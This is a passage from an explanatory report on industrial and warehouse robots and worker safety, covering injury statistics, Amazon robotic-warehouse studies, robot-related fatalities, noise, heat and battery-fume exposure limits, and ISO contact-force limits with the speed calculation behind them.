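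A useful lifting rating would start with the weight, height, reach, pace and hours of the whole task, and would also state:

- whether the payload includes the gripper
- the reach and height where the robot puts the load down, since the NIOSH equation also uses measurements from both ends of the lift, as Medical Algorithms' *Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation* notes
- the type of container and how the robot grips it
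- whether the robot walks, turns or squats with the load
- the room temperature, and how long the robot can work before it has to slow down
- the software version
- how many lifts the maker tested and how many failed
- what the robot does with the load when it gets too hot or runs low on charge

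## Whether injuries fall when robots take over lifting

Employers who give lifting to robots usually change the rest of the work too, and the robots can injure people. Injury records give some idea of the net effect, but most don't separate workplaces with robots from those without.

### How many injuries come from overexertion

A lifting robot should mainly prevent overexertion injuries, such as a strained back. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) groups overexertion with repetitive motion and "bodily conditions". For 2023 and 2024 combined, US private employers reported 946,290 cases in this group in which the worker missed work, changed jobs or had restricted duties. That is 44.7 cases a year for every 10,000 full-time workers. The group made up 32% of all such cases, more than any other cause. Its median case disrupted work for 24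 days, compared with 14 days across all causes.

These figures cover all of private industry, and the release has no separate overexertion figures for warehousing or manufacturing. The rate in warehouses is probably well above 44.7, since their overall injury rate is about twice the average. Robots that take over lifting could prevent only some overexertion injuries, because the category also includes strain from repeated light movements. The Bureau changed its injury codes with the 2023 data, so a comparison with earlier years can't show whether robots have made a difference.

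The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its 2025 totals in November 2026. *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters* (Gelman, 2026), a lawyer's commentary on the release, reports 2.4 million injuries and illnesses, 3% fewer than in 2024, and an unchanged rate of 2.3 per 100 full-time workers. About half of the decrease was in illnesses, mostly respiratory ones, which are unrelated to lifting. The Bureau publishes details such as causes only for two-year periods, so the latest overexertion data are for 2023–24.

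### Amazon warehouses with and without robots

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), the most direct test of warehouse robots, compared yearly injury records for 2016 to 2020 from 141 Amazon fulfillment centers, some with robots and some without. Amazon's robots in those years were mostly low, wheeled machines that carried shelves of goods to workers at fixed stations. They spared people long walks and some heavy lifting, but people still picked up each item by hand.

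George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) classes an injury as severe if the worker missed days of work. Severe injuries were 40% lower at the robotic centers, while non-severe injuries were 77% higher. Severe injuries included broken bones and bad falls. Typical non-severe injuries were sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems, which often led to lighter duties.

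These percentages don't show whether total injuries rose or fell, because that depends on the starting mix of severe and non-severe injuries. At a warehouse with five of each per 100 workers, the total would rise from 10 to about 12. At one with eight severe injuries and two non-severe ones, it would fall from 10 to about 8.

A higher injury total may still be an improvement if the injuries are milder. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found that only 15% of claims involved eight or more days off work, but those claims accounted for 91% of the costs. Measured by compensation costs, Amazon's robots may well have reduced the overall harm. However, those costs don't include a sore wrist that a worker puts up with for years.

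Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in non-severe injuries to a faster pace. Walking between shelves gives workers a break from lifting. When robots bring the shelves, workers can pick almost without stopping and repeat the same few movements all day. The researchers also analyzed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. People at robotic centers described the job as "not physically exhausting", but some reported targets two to three times as high as those at other centers.

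In the NIOSH equation, a fast enough lifting pace reduces the recommended weight limit to zero. An employer could therefore remove every heavy box and still leave a job that exceeds the limit.

To test whether pace was the cause, the researchers looked at busy periods such as Prime Day and Black Friday. In those periods, sprains and strains at robotic centers rose more than they did at other centers, and more than cuts, bruises and fractures did. This fits the explanation and makes it less likely that robotic centers simply reported more injuries of every kind. It doesn't rule out other differences, since Amazon did not assign robots to warehouses at random, and newer buildings may have had less experienced staff or handled different goods.

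Other comparisons of Amazon sites seem to contradict the study. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) summarizes an investigation by the news organization Reveal, which obtained internal records from more than 150 warehouses. OnLabor, a labor law blog, cites a similar figure from the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions. Amazon, however, says its own data for 2022 show lower injury rates at robotic sites.

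| Source of figures | Years | Injuries counted | Robotic sites compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burtch and colleagues | 2016–2020 | With missed work | 40% lower |
| | | Without missed work | 77% higher |
| Reveal | 2016–2019 | With missed work or restricted duties | 50% higher |
| Strategic Organizing Center | 2019 | With missed work or restricted duties | 54% higher |
| Amazon | 2022 | All recordable injuries | Lower |
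| | | With missed work | Lower |

Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of a serious injury. A wrist strain that moves a packer to light duty is "serious" in the Reveal and union figures but non-severe in the academic study. Robots could therefore reduce missed work and still raise the "serious" injury rate. Amazon disputed Reveal's definition and said that giving workers time to recover inflated the numbers.

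Amazon claimed that recordable injuries of all kinds were lower at its robotic sites in 2022, and differences in how injuries are defined don't explain this. The company may have improved those sites after 2020, or its other sites may have included buildings with more dangerous work. A simple comparison of averages can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Industrial robots and injuries in factories

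The evidence from factories is more favorable. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared workplace injury rates across US commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. It measured robot exposure for each zone as a whole, so it doesn't identify which workplaces had robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 workers a year. That increase equals 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers, according to EHS Today's *Industrial Robots Can Reduce Injuries* (2024).

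In an earlier version of the paper, Gihleb and colleagues estimated the reduction at about 16% overall and 28% in manufacturing, and found no detectable effect in sectors with less exposure to robots. This strengthens the case that robots were responsible, because a more general cause, such as stricter enforcement in areas with many robots, should have reduced injuries in other sectors too.

The size of the effect may not carry over to today's workplaces. If 1.2 fewer injuries per 100 workers is a 16% drop, the starting rate was about 7.5 per 100, more than three times the current US average. The injury data came from an OSHA sample of high-hazard industries, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Robots, and Our Physical and Mental Health*. That description fits an OSHA survey whose final data were for 2011, before most warehouses had robots. According to the same summary,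 most of the avoided injuries would have led to missed work, restricted duties or a job transfer, and the study found no effect on more severe injuries.

In German data tracking the same people over time, a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure reduced the physical intensity of their jobs by 4% and disability by 5%. These results support the idea that robots took over some of the hardest physical work. In the US, however, areas with more robots also had more drug- and alcohol-related deaths and more mental health problems, which workplace injury counts don't include.

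Suresh and colleagues cite a review of 63 cases in which small manufacturers used robots or other automation as a safety measure. Most of these projects reduced the risk factors for muscle and joint injuries, though this does not show that injuries themselves fell. Suresh and colleagues also cite research from developing countries in which injuries rose during the first years of robot use and fell later as safety rules took effect. A study that ended after a year or two could therefore overstate the long-term danger of robots.

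The difference between the factory and Amazon results probably depends on whether the robot feeds a machine or a person. A robot that loads a press takes over a person's task, and no one has to work faster if the robot speeds up. Amazon's robots bring shelves to people, who have to keep up. By this reasoning, having Digit feed the parts washer at Schaeffler should be safer for workers than having a robot unload cartons onto a line where people sort them. An employer could lower the risk on the sorting line by setting its speed to suit the people working there and rotating them between tasks.

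### Deaths and injuries caused by robots

Robots have killed few workers compared with the thousands who die on the job in the US each year. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths over 26 years, 32 of them in manufacturing. In 32 of the 41 deaths, the robot was moving under its own power when it struck or crushed the person.

At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. Twelve of these involved clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting, short jobs during which a worker may be tempted to leave the power on. In 1984, for example, a die-casting robot killed a worker who had entered the guarded area around it without shutting it down. According to NIOSH's *Occupational Fatality* (1985), the barrier probably worked better against accidental entry than deliberate entry. Layne recommends full power shutdown and lockout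 for such work, in addition to guarding.

Mobile robots can be just as dangerous to someone trying to fix a problem. Layne describes a laser-guided forklift that restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. Vehicles like that have no cage around them, so a worker approaching one doesn't cross any obvious boundary.

Nonfatal injuries are more common than deaths. Since 2015, employers under federal OSHA have had to report injuries that involve a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues found 77 robot accidents and 93 resulting injuries in these reports for 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots mostly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly caused fractures to the legs and feet. The researchers called for guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect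 individual hands and feet, since a system that detects only whole people may miss a finger.

The Ohio study by Suresh and colleagues, the largest of its kind, covers much milder injuries as well.

| Records | Years | Cases | Fixed robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths | 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 34 | 7 |
| OSHA severe injury reports | 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 54 | 23 |
| Ohio compensation claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 937 | 64 |

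The type of robot was unclear in the other 75 Ohio claims. Only four claims came from transportation, warehousing and utilities, so the Ohio data contain almost no information about warehouse robots. None of the three datasets extends past 2022, and they mostly cover fixed arms and wheeled machines, so they can't show how often a humanoid carrying totes would hurt someone.

Robots don't always remove overexertion from the jobs around them. In Ohio, 222 claims, or 21%, involved overexertion or similar strain. Workers hurt themselves lifting robot parts, pushing robotic equipment, or making repeated, forceful movements while loading and unloading a robot. These claims cost an average of $10,121, almost twice the average for injuries from contact with objects and equipment. An employer who buys a robot to protect workers' backs should also check how people load, move and repair it.

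Injury claims involving robots fell by 51% in Ohio between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards and improvements in the robots may have contributed. That is plausible, but Ohio also lost many manufacturing jobs during those years, and the study had no count of people who worked near robots, so researchers can't calculate an injury rate.

The death count has the same problem. Deaths stayed at seven to nine per five- or six-year period, while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. The risk per robot probably fell, but the US records alone can't prove it.

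### Why injury records miss robot cases

The injury codes Layne used had no separate category for robots. A code for medical equipment, for instance, covered surgical robots along with many other machines. A death involving a robot arm could appear under assembly machinery, metalworking machinery or something else, depending on what the arm did.

Researchers therefore have to search the written descriptions of accidents for words such as "robot", "driverless" or "exoskeleton". If a supervisor writes that "the machine" hit someone, the search may miss the case. It can also pick up irrelevant cases, such as the death of a robot operator in an accident that didn't involve a robot. Suresh and colleagues began with 2,399 possible claims and kept 1,076 after three reviewers had checked each one.

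Even basic counts of robot-related deaths can disagree. NIOSH had earlier identified at least 61 for 1992 to 2015, according to EHS Today, while Layne counted 41 over a period two years longer. A broader definition of "robot" might explain the higher figure. NIOSH also described a 1984 death as the first documented robot fatality in the US, but Layne dates the first to 1979, when a robot arm struck and killed a worker in a car plant.

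Missing details make the causes harder to study. In Ohio, 55% of claims didn't make clear whether the robot was in a cage. Suresh and colleagues classed 76% of claims as "collaborative", but they applied that label to uses such as welding and material handling, so the figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of the injuries came from modern robots designed to work beside people. In Layne's data, the share of deaths linked to maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but officials also began writing longer descriptions, so maintenance may not have become more dangerous.

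Each set of records also has gaps. OSHA's severe injury reports leave out states that run their own safety programs, including Michigan, where six of the 41 deaths Layne counted occurred. Ohio's database leaves out employers that insure themselves, which may include some of the largest factories. The national injury survey relies on employers' own logs, and Workplace Material Handling & Safety reported that OSHA has cited six Amazon warehouses for failing to record or report injuries properly.

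The benefits of robots are also hard to see in the codes, because a record of a strained back doesn't show whether the employer had a lifting robot, and nobody files a report when a robot prevents an injury. Gihleb and colleagues therefore had to estimate exposure to robots for whole commuting zones. For the same reason, the Amazon study is useful even though it covers only one company.

Layne reported in 2023 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering separate robot codes, which would make future cases much easier to find. More recent national figures on robot deaths are hard to find. NIOSH's web page *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024, updated October 2026) still cites Layne's study, whose data end in 2017. For humanoids, a useful record would also need to state whether the robot was walking, carrying a load or falling. Otherwise, if a two-legged robot fell onto someone, the case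 could be recorded as a worker struck by a falling object.

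## Noise, heat and chemical exposure limits where robots work

Injury records capture sudden accidents better than slow harm. About 22 million US workers face hazardous noise, according to the *Noise* chapter of OSHA's manual for inspectors, but employers reported only 16,900 cases of hearing loss in 2019. Noise usually takes years to damage hearing, typically without pain, so a worker may not notice the damage until it is permanent. Regulators therefore limit exposure to hazards like this.

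### How an exposure limit works

An exposure limit is based on a particular harm to the body. Researchers estimate how the risk of that harm grows with the dose, which combines the strength and duration of the exposure. A regulator then chooses a dose it considers acceptable and a period over which to average it.

The averaging period for an exposure limit depends on how quickly the harm happens. For carbon monoxide, OSHA allows an average of 50 parts per million (ppm) over eight hours, so a worker could spend half a shift at 70 ppm and the other half at 30 ppm. Hydrogen chloride immediately irritates the eyes and airways, so OSHA sets a ceiling of 5 ppm that exposure must never exceed.

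Loud noise damages hair cells in the inner ear, which turn vibrations into nerve signals. Hearing can recover from one noisy day, but repeated exposure destroys the cells. Safety specialists measure noise in A-weighted decibels (dBA), which give more weight to the frequencies that matter most for human hearing. The scale is logarithmic, and each increase of 3 decibels doubles the sound energy.

OSHA allows an average of 90 dBA over eight hours and halves the permitted time for every 5 dBA above that. eCFR's *Occupational noise exposure*, the online text of OSHA's noise rule, lists the permitted hours (T) for each sound level (L), which follow this formula:

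T = 8/2^((L − 90)/5)

If the noise changes during the day, the employer divides the hours at each level (C) by the hours permitted at that level, and adds up the results:

dose = 100 × (C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + …)

A dose above 100% exceeds the limit. Suppose a worker spends four hours feeding a metal press at 95 dBA and four hours packing parts at 90 dBA:

- At 95 dBA, T = 8/2¹ = 4 hours
- At 90 dBA, T = 8/2⁰ = 8 hours
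- Dose = 100 × (4/4 + 4/8) = 150%

That dose equals a steady 92.9 dBA for eight hours. The employer must first try feasible ways to quiet the machines or shorten the exposure, and provide hearing protectors if those fall short. At a dose of 50%, equivalent to 85 dBA over eight hours, the employer must already offer hearing tests, free protectors and training.

If a robot takes over the press and the worker spends those four hours in a quiet room, the dose falls to 50%. If the worker still has to spend half an hour at the press clearing jams, the dose is 62.5%. The worker is now well within the legal limit, but the employer still has to provide the hearing tests.

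### Why NIOSH recommends a stricter noise limit

NIOSH recommends a limit of 85 dBA over eight hours and halves the allowed exposure time for every 3 dBA above that. The gap between the two rules widens quickly as the noise gets louder. The NIOSH times below come from the agency's *Understanding Noise Exposure Limits*.

| Sound level | Time OSHA allows | Time NIOSH recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 91 dBA | 7 hours | 2 hours |
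| 94 dBA | 4.6 hours | 1 hour |
| 97 dBA | 3 hours | 30 minutes |
| 100 dBA | 2 hours | 15 minutes |

Under the NIOSH rule, the same shift at the press and packing station gives a dose of about 660%.

OSHA's noise limits date from a 1969 rule for federal contractors. NIOSH proposed 85 dBA in 1972, but OSHA's advisory committee kept the limit at 90 dBA the following year. OSHA knew that sound energy doubles every 3 decibels, but it chose to halve the permitted exposure time for every 5-decibel increase, to allow for the time workers spend away from the noise. That allowance makes less sense for someone stationed beside an automated line that runs continuously.

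NIOSH also used the 5-decibel rule at first, but switched to 3 in its *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998) because it judged that the evidence better supported 3. In the same document, NIOSH estimates that 40 years at 90 dBA gives workers a 25% excess risk of hearing loss, beyond the risk they would face without the noise, and that 40 years at 85 dBA gives them an 8% excess risk. Even at the stricter limit, then, about one worker in 12 would have hearing loss from the job. Like the load constant in the lifting equation, that limit reflects a decision about how many people to protect.

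Both rules also treat noise separately from chemicals. According to OSHA's manual for inspectors, solvents such as toluene and gases such as carbon monoxide can worsen hearing damage even when the noise is below the legal limit. A paint shop worker could therefore lose some hearing even if every exposure is within its limit.

### OSHA's unfinished heat rule

OSHA has no heat limit in force. In August 2024 it proposed a rule for indoor and outdoor work that would require employers to act when the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, reaches 80°F, and to do more above 90°F. *Congress may kill the federal heat rule before OSHA can* (Garza, 2026) describes requirements for water, rest and shade, and for letting workers get used to the heat gradually. About three-quarters of workplace heat deaths happen in a worker's first week, so a single limit for everyone would miss much of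 the risk.

OSHA finished hearings on its proposed heat standard in July 2025 and stopped taking comments that October. According to AIHA's *Regulatory Agenda Previews OSHA Actions on Emergency Response, Substance-Specific Standards* (2026), the agency planned to publish a supplemental proposal in December 2026 and take final action in October 2027. The Department of Labor, which oversees OSHA, says it will finish the standard while trying to avoid "excessive burdens" that commenters identified, so the final version will probably demand less of employers than the 2024 proposal.

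Congress may block OSHA's proposed heat standard before it is finalized. In July 2026, a House committee approved H.R. 6213 in a party-line vote. The bill would bar OSHA from finalizing the standard or any substantially similar one, much as the Congressional Review Act did with ergonomics. Garza could not get a date for a full House vote, and the rule was still unfinished in mid-October, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *The Heat Stress Standard and the Employer's Decision Dilemma* (2026).

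OSHA can cite employers for dangerous heat under the general duty clause. In April 2026 it revised its heat inspection program to focus on 55 high-risk industries and dropped its target for the number of inspections, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *OSHA Refines Heat Enforcement Strategy While Federal Heat Rule Remains Pending*. The program now runs through 2031 (Occupational Health & Safety, *Federal Heat Safety Enforcement Program Extended Through 2031*, 2026).

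### Sending a robot instead of a person

OSHA's exposure limits protect employees. An employer does not breach them by running a robot in an unoccupied room at 110 dBA or in air full of solvent vapor, because nobody there is exposed. The employer still has to stop the noise or vapor from reaching people next door, and fire and pollution laws still apply.

Safety specialists generally prefer keeping people away from a hazard to giving them protective equipment. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* puts elimination and substitution first, then engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation, then changes to working practices. Protective equipment comes last because it works only if each person wears it correctly all day. Hearing protectors, for example, are labeled with noise reductions measured in a laboratory, where people fit them more carefully than workers do. NIOSH therefore counts only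 half of the labeled reduction for earplugs that the wearer molds to fit, and 30% for other earplugs.

A robot can replace a person in a hazardous area without removing the hazard, so it is closer to an engineering control than to elimination. Technicians still go in to repair it, cleaners to remove dust and spills, and rescuers if someone gets hurt. In a room at 110 dBA, OSHA allows 30 minutes of exposure a day, but a technician without hearing protection would reach the NIOSH daily limit in about 90 seconds.

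Other OSHA rules cover these visits:

- **Maintenance:** The lockout/tagout rule applies as usual.
- **Tanks and other confined spaces:** Where such a space could contain a serious hazard, the employer needs a permit system, an attendant outside and a plan for rescue.
- **Air that could quickly kill or disable someone:** Workers need their own air supply, and someone must stand by outside.

OSHA defines entry to a confined space as a person passing through the opening, so an employer can send in a robot to clean a tank without triggering the entry requirements. But if the robot gets stuck, someone may have to go in after it. A cable strong enough to pull the robot out could avoid that.

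Employers should also be wary of letting conditions get worse after the robot arrives. Turning down the ventilation in a room where nobody normally works saves money, but it makes the next repair more dangerous. Repairs are already risky, since more than half of the robot-related deaths that Layne counted happened during maintenance.

AIHA reports that OSHA expects to issue a final rule on emergency response in April 2027. The rule would replace a 1980 standard that covers only firefighters, and would extend protection to technical search and rescue teams.

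### Noise from robots

Robots can also expose the people around them to noise, laser light and fumes. OSHA lists noise, fumes, heat and "potentially hazardous light" among the hazards of robot installations.

Small electric arms are often quieter than 70 dBA, but their tools and the work itself can be much louder. Common sources are grinders, bursts of compressed air and metal parts landing in a bin. The ordinary noise rule applies to all of them, and the peak of an impact has an additional limit of 140 decibels. According to OSHA's manual for inspectors, sudden impacts harm hearing much more than continuous noise does.

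Robots that each meet a noise limit alone can exceed it when they work together. Doubling the number of equally loud machines adds 3 decibels, so if one robot produces 78 dBA at a worker's ear, eight at the same distance produce 87 dBA. Over an eight-hour shift, that level is within OSHA's limit but exceeds NIOSH's, and it is loud enough to require hearing tests. OSHA also requires employers to measure noise again if new equipment could expose more workers to 85 dBA or above. Buyers should therefore ask how loud the whole installation will be.

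In the open, machine noise of 90 dBA at 1 meter falls to 84 dBA at 2 meters and 78 dBA at 4 meters. It falls more slowly in a warehouse because the walls and other hard surfaces reflect the sound.

### Laser scanners

Many mobile robots navigate with laser scanners, which sweep a beam around the room and time its reflections. The beam is often infrared, so people can't see it and don't blink or look away. A strong enough beam could burn the retina.

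The US Food and Drug Administration regulates the makers of laser products and sorts the products into classes by how dangerous they are. Scanners for use around people are normally Class 1, the safest. Their beams should not injure anyone in normal use, but may do so if a technician opens the housing. A laser welding tool on a robot arm can be Class 4, the most dangerous, and even its reflected beam can blind someone.

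OSHA has a laser rule for construction but none for warehouses and factories, where it has to use more general requirements, such as its eye protection rule or the general duty clause.

### Fumes from a burning battery

Most mobile robots and humanoids carry lithium-ion batteries. If one cell fails, its heat can damage neighboring cells and set off a chain reaction called thermal runaway. OSHA's *Lithium-ion Battery Safety*, a fact sheet from January 2025, lists manufacturing defects, physical damage, extreme temperatures and improper charging as possible causes. A bad fall could physically damage the battery of a two-legged robot. A resulting fire can release gases including carbon monoxide, hydrogen chloride, hydrogen cyanide and hydrogen fluoride.

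OSHA's limit for hydrogen fluoride is an average of 3 ppm over eight hours, which is of little use in a fire. A worker could breathe 90 ppm for 16 minutes, and clean air for the rest of the shift, without exceeding that average:

90 × 16/480 = 3 ppm

NIOSH considers 30 ppm of hydrogen fluoride immediately dangerous to life or health. Employers should therefore plan to evacuate everyone at the first sign of smoke or venting gas, without waiting for a measurement. People who seem unharmed may still need medical attention. An OSHA bulletin warns that hydrofluoric acid, which can form when fluorine from a battery mixes with water vapor, may have no noticeable effect on the skin until hours after contact.

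No OSHA standard specifically covers lithium-ion batteries, so the fact sheet points to general rules on air contaminants, respirators, fire prevention and emergency response, and to the general duty clause. It also warns that some of OSHA's chemical limits may be out of date and advises employers to consider stricter ones from other organizations. Emergency plans should follow the battery maker's instructions and guidance from the National Fire Protection Association.

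In November 2026, OSHA announced a web page on safely making, using, storing, shipping and recycling lithium-ion batteries. The page draws on OSHA's own standards, consensus standards and existing guidance, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Launches Webpage on Safe Handling of Lithium-Ion Batteries at Work* (2026). Like OSHA's page on heavy lifting, it is only advice. San Mateo County in California has drawn up its own battery provisions.

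### What limits the machine itself

A robot has no hearing or lungs to protect, so its maker states the conditions in which it should keep working. Operating temperature is usually given as a range, such as Boston Dynamics' −20 to 40°C (−4 to 104°F) for Atlas. Above such a range, motors and electronics may overheat. In the cold, batteries deliver less power, and charging a lithium-ion battery below freezing can permanently damage it.

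Humidity makes heat harder on people because it slows the evaporation of sweat, but it doesn't affect motors this way. On July 26, 2026, Las Vegas reached 111°F and Orlando 97°F, but Occupational Health & Safety points out that the heat index warning was the same in both cities because Orlando was more humid. Las Vegas was the harder place for a robot. The motor in the earlier example, which must stay below 80°C, could sustain about 9% less torque there than in Orlando. The heat in Las Vegas also exceeded the manufacturer's rating for Atlas, while a person used to the heat could have worked there in short spells with water, shade and rest.

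Robot makers rate protection against dust and water with a two-digit international code called IP (ingress protection). The first digit runs from 0 to 6 for solid objects and dust, and the second from 0 to 9 for water. An IP67 robot keeps out all dust and can survive half an hour under a meter of water. It may still fail when hosed down, because water jets are a separate test. A food factory that washes its equipment every night should look for a rating that covers jets. The code also doesn't cover corrosive chemicals, which can eat through a seal that keeps out water.

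Temperature and IP ratings mainly protect the robot, but certification for explosive atmospheres protects people, because a spark or hot surface on a robot could ignite flammable gas or dust. OSHA requires electrical equipment in these atmospheres to be suitable for the particular hazard, which usually means an independent laboratory has tested and approved it. Makers of paint-spraying robots often fill the arm's housing with clean air under pressure so that solvent vapor can't reach the motors. This is harder on a humanoid, which has dozens of joints and a large battery. The draft international standard for balancing robots excludes some environments from its scope.

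Some of these areas are open to workers but not to ordinary robots. In a distillery, for example, workers move containers of alcohol, and OSHA limits their exposure to an average of 1,000 ppm of ethanol over eight hours. Ethanol vapor can ignite only above about 33,000 ppm, so the air may normally be well within the legal limit and far from explosive. But a leak could quickly raise the concentration to an explosive level, so the employer has to treat the area around the containers as hazardous. A worker with suitable tools and clothing can carry a 30-pound container through that area, while a warehouse robot that can lift 50 pounds has to stay outside unless it has the right certification.

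## Limits on how hard a robot may touch a person

A moving robot can injure a person in a fraction of a second, while most noise damage takes longer. In 2016 ISO published limits on contact force and pressure in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people without fences. In 2025 ISO moved these limits unchanged into an annex of ISO 10218-2, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026).

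Force is the total push, in newtons (N), and pressure is the push on each square centimeter of skin. The corner of a metal part can break the skin with little force. A padded arm leaning on someone's chest can exert a lot of force at low pressure. Padding doesn't remove the need for a force limit, because a soft blow can still injure deeper tissue or knock someone over. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from DGUV, Germany's association of statutory accident insurers, treats a contact as unacceptable if it exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit.

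The limits also depend on whether the person can move away. In clamping, the robot traps a body part against something solid, such as a hand against a tabletop. In an impact, it bumps someone who is free to recoil, and the contact lasts less than half a second. People tolerate brief loads better, so the standard allows twice as much force and pressure in an impact as in clamping, except on the head. The limits in the table come from DGUV, and the stiffness and mass values come from the standard, as listed in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023).

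| Body region | Pressure, clamped (N/cm²) | Force, clamped (N) | Force, brief impact (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | 130 | 150 | 4.4 |
| Face | 110 | 65 | 65 | 75 | 4.4 |
| Neck | 140–210 | 150 | 300 | 50 | 1.2 |
| Back and shoulders | 160–210 | 210 | 420 | 35 | 40 |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 | 10 | 40 |
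| Pelvis | 210 | 180 | 360 | 25 | 40 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 190–220 | 150 | 300 | 30 | 3 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 180–190 | 160 | 320 | 40 | 2 |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Thighs and knees | 220–250 | 220 | 440 | 50 | 75 |
| Lower legs | 210–220 | 130 | 260 | 60 | 75 |

The clamping limit for the chest, 140 N, is about the weight of 14 kg. Stiffness is the force needed to press the body surface in by 1 mm. Effective mass is the mass that has to move when the robot hits a given part of the body. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the standard uses 2 kg because the upper arm and shoulder also move. For the legs it uses the mass of the whole body, since a standing person can't easily pull a leg away.

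Integrators check a finished installation by running the robot into a measuring device that imitates flesh with a spring and sometimes a pad. DGUV recommends inspecting the installation yearly and repeating the measurements after a change to the program or the equipment, so a new gripper may invalidate the earlier results.

### The experiments behind the limits

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz in Germany, which tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66 at 29 points on the body. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes the method. The researchers held each person still with equipment such as vacuum mattresses and pressed a rounded square plunger, 14 mm wide, against the skin. The force rose by 2 to 5 newtons a second until the person pushed a button to signal that it had begun to hurt.

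Pain thresholds varied widely between people. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports a median threshold of 66 N/cm² at the chewing muscle, but a tenth of the subjects felt pain by 34 N/cm² and another tenth only above 182 N/cm². The standard uses the third quartile as its limit, which is 110 N/cm² for this muscle, so about three-quarters of the subjects felt pain at or below the pressure it allows.

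The NIOSH committee was far more protective when it chose a weight that 75% of women would accept. The difference is defensible because people lift boxes all day, but a robot should rarely hit anyone. The Mainz tests also caused only 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements.

The evidence for the force limits is weaker. The German insurers' research institute derived them from 180 published sources, looking for forces that would not cause even minor injury. According to a later research report for DGUV, nobody had verified these limits in experiments on people.

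Behrens, Pliske and colleagues then tested 112 people for *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022). They tested clamping with a slow press like the one in Mainz. To test impacts, they swung a pendulum of 6.5 or 16.5 kg into the person, a little faster each time, until the person said it hurt. The subjects wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they would not tense their muscles before a blow. The table compares the standard's force limits with those Behrens and colleagues propose.

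| Body part | Standard, clamped (N) | Proposed, clamped (N) | Standard, impact (N) | Proposed, impact (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder joint | 210 | 60 | 420 | 100 |
| Chest muscle | 140 | 60 | 280 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 220 | 90 |
| Thigh | 220 | 140 | 440 | 200 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 150 | 280 | 250 |
| Pad of the forefinger | 140 | 150 | 280 | 390 |

The standard's limits are close to the measured pain thresholds for hands but far above them for the trunk. A robot could hit someone's chest two and a half times as hard as the proposed limit and still comply with the standard. The comparison may somewhat overstate the gap, because the test surface was a foam disc only 3 cm across, and a wider surface would spread the force. The impact figure for the chest muscle also comes from just ten men.

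The rule that an impact may be twice as forceful as clamping is about right on average but allows too much force on some parts of the body. For blunt contact, the ratio of impact to clamping force averaged 1.8 across the body and ranged from 1.1 to 2.7.

Behrens and colleagues also repeated the Mainz pressure test on 11 people and found much lower thresholds. For the abdomen, 90% of people's thresholds fell below 49 N/cm², compared with 335 in Mainz. They argue that a pressure of 335 N/cm² should take about 335 N of force, yet the Mainz researchers reported only 36 N. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (2019), Park, Han and colleagues tested 90 Korean men at 15 points, and their results were much closer to the newer German ones. The standard's pressure limits are therefore probably too high for soft parts of the body. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical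 requirements* says that standards committees have received the new findings and will consider them in the next revision.

### How a force limit becomes a speed limit

An engineer can limit the robot's speed but can't directly set the force of an accidental collision. The standard models the robot as an effective mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as an effective mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring with stiffness k.

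The flesh compresses until the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is:

m_R × v/(m_R + m_H)

By then, the two masses together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The difference is:

½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

This energy has gone into compressing the flesh. A spring under force F stores F²/(2k), so setting the two amounts equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within the limit:

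v = F/√(μk)

For the robot's effective mass, the standard uses:

m_R = M/2 + m_L

M is the mass of the robot's moving parts, and m_L is the payload, including the gripper. The formula includes only half of M, which makes sense for an arm because the parts near its base move much less than its hand.

Suppose an arm with 60 kg of moving parts bumps a person's chest. The force limit is 280 N, the stiffness is 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m), and the effective mass of the chest is 40 kg.

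- **Empty:** m_R = 30 kg and μ = 30 × 40/70 ≈ 17.1 kg, so v = 280/√(17.1 × 25,000) ≈ 0.43 m/s
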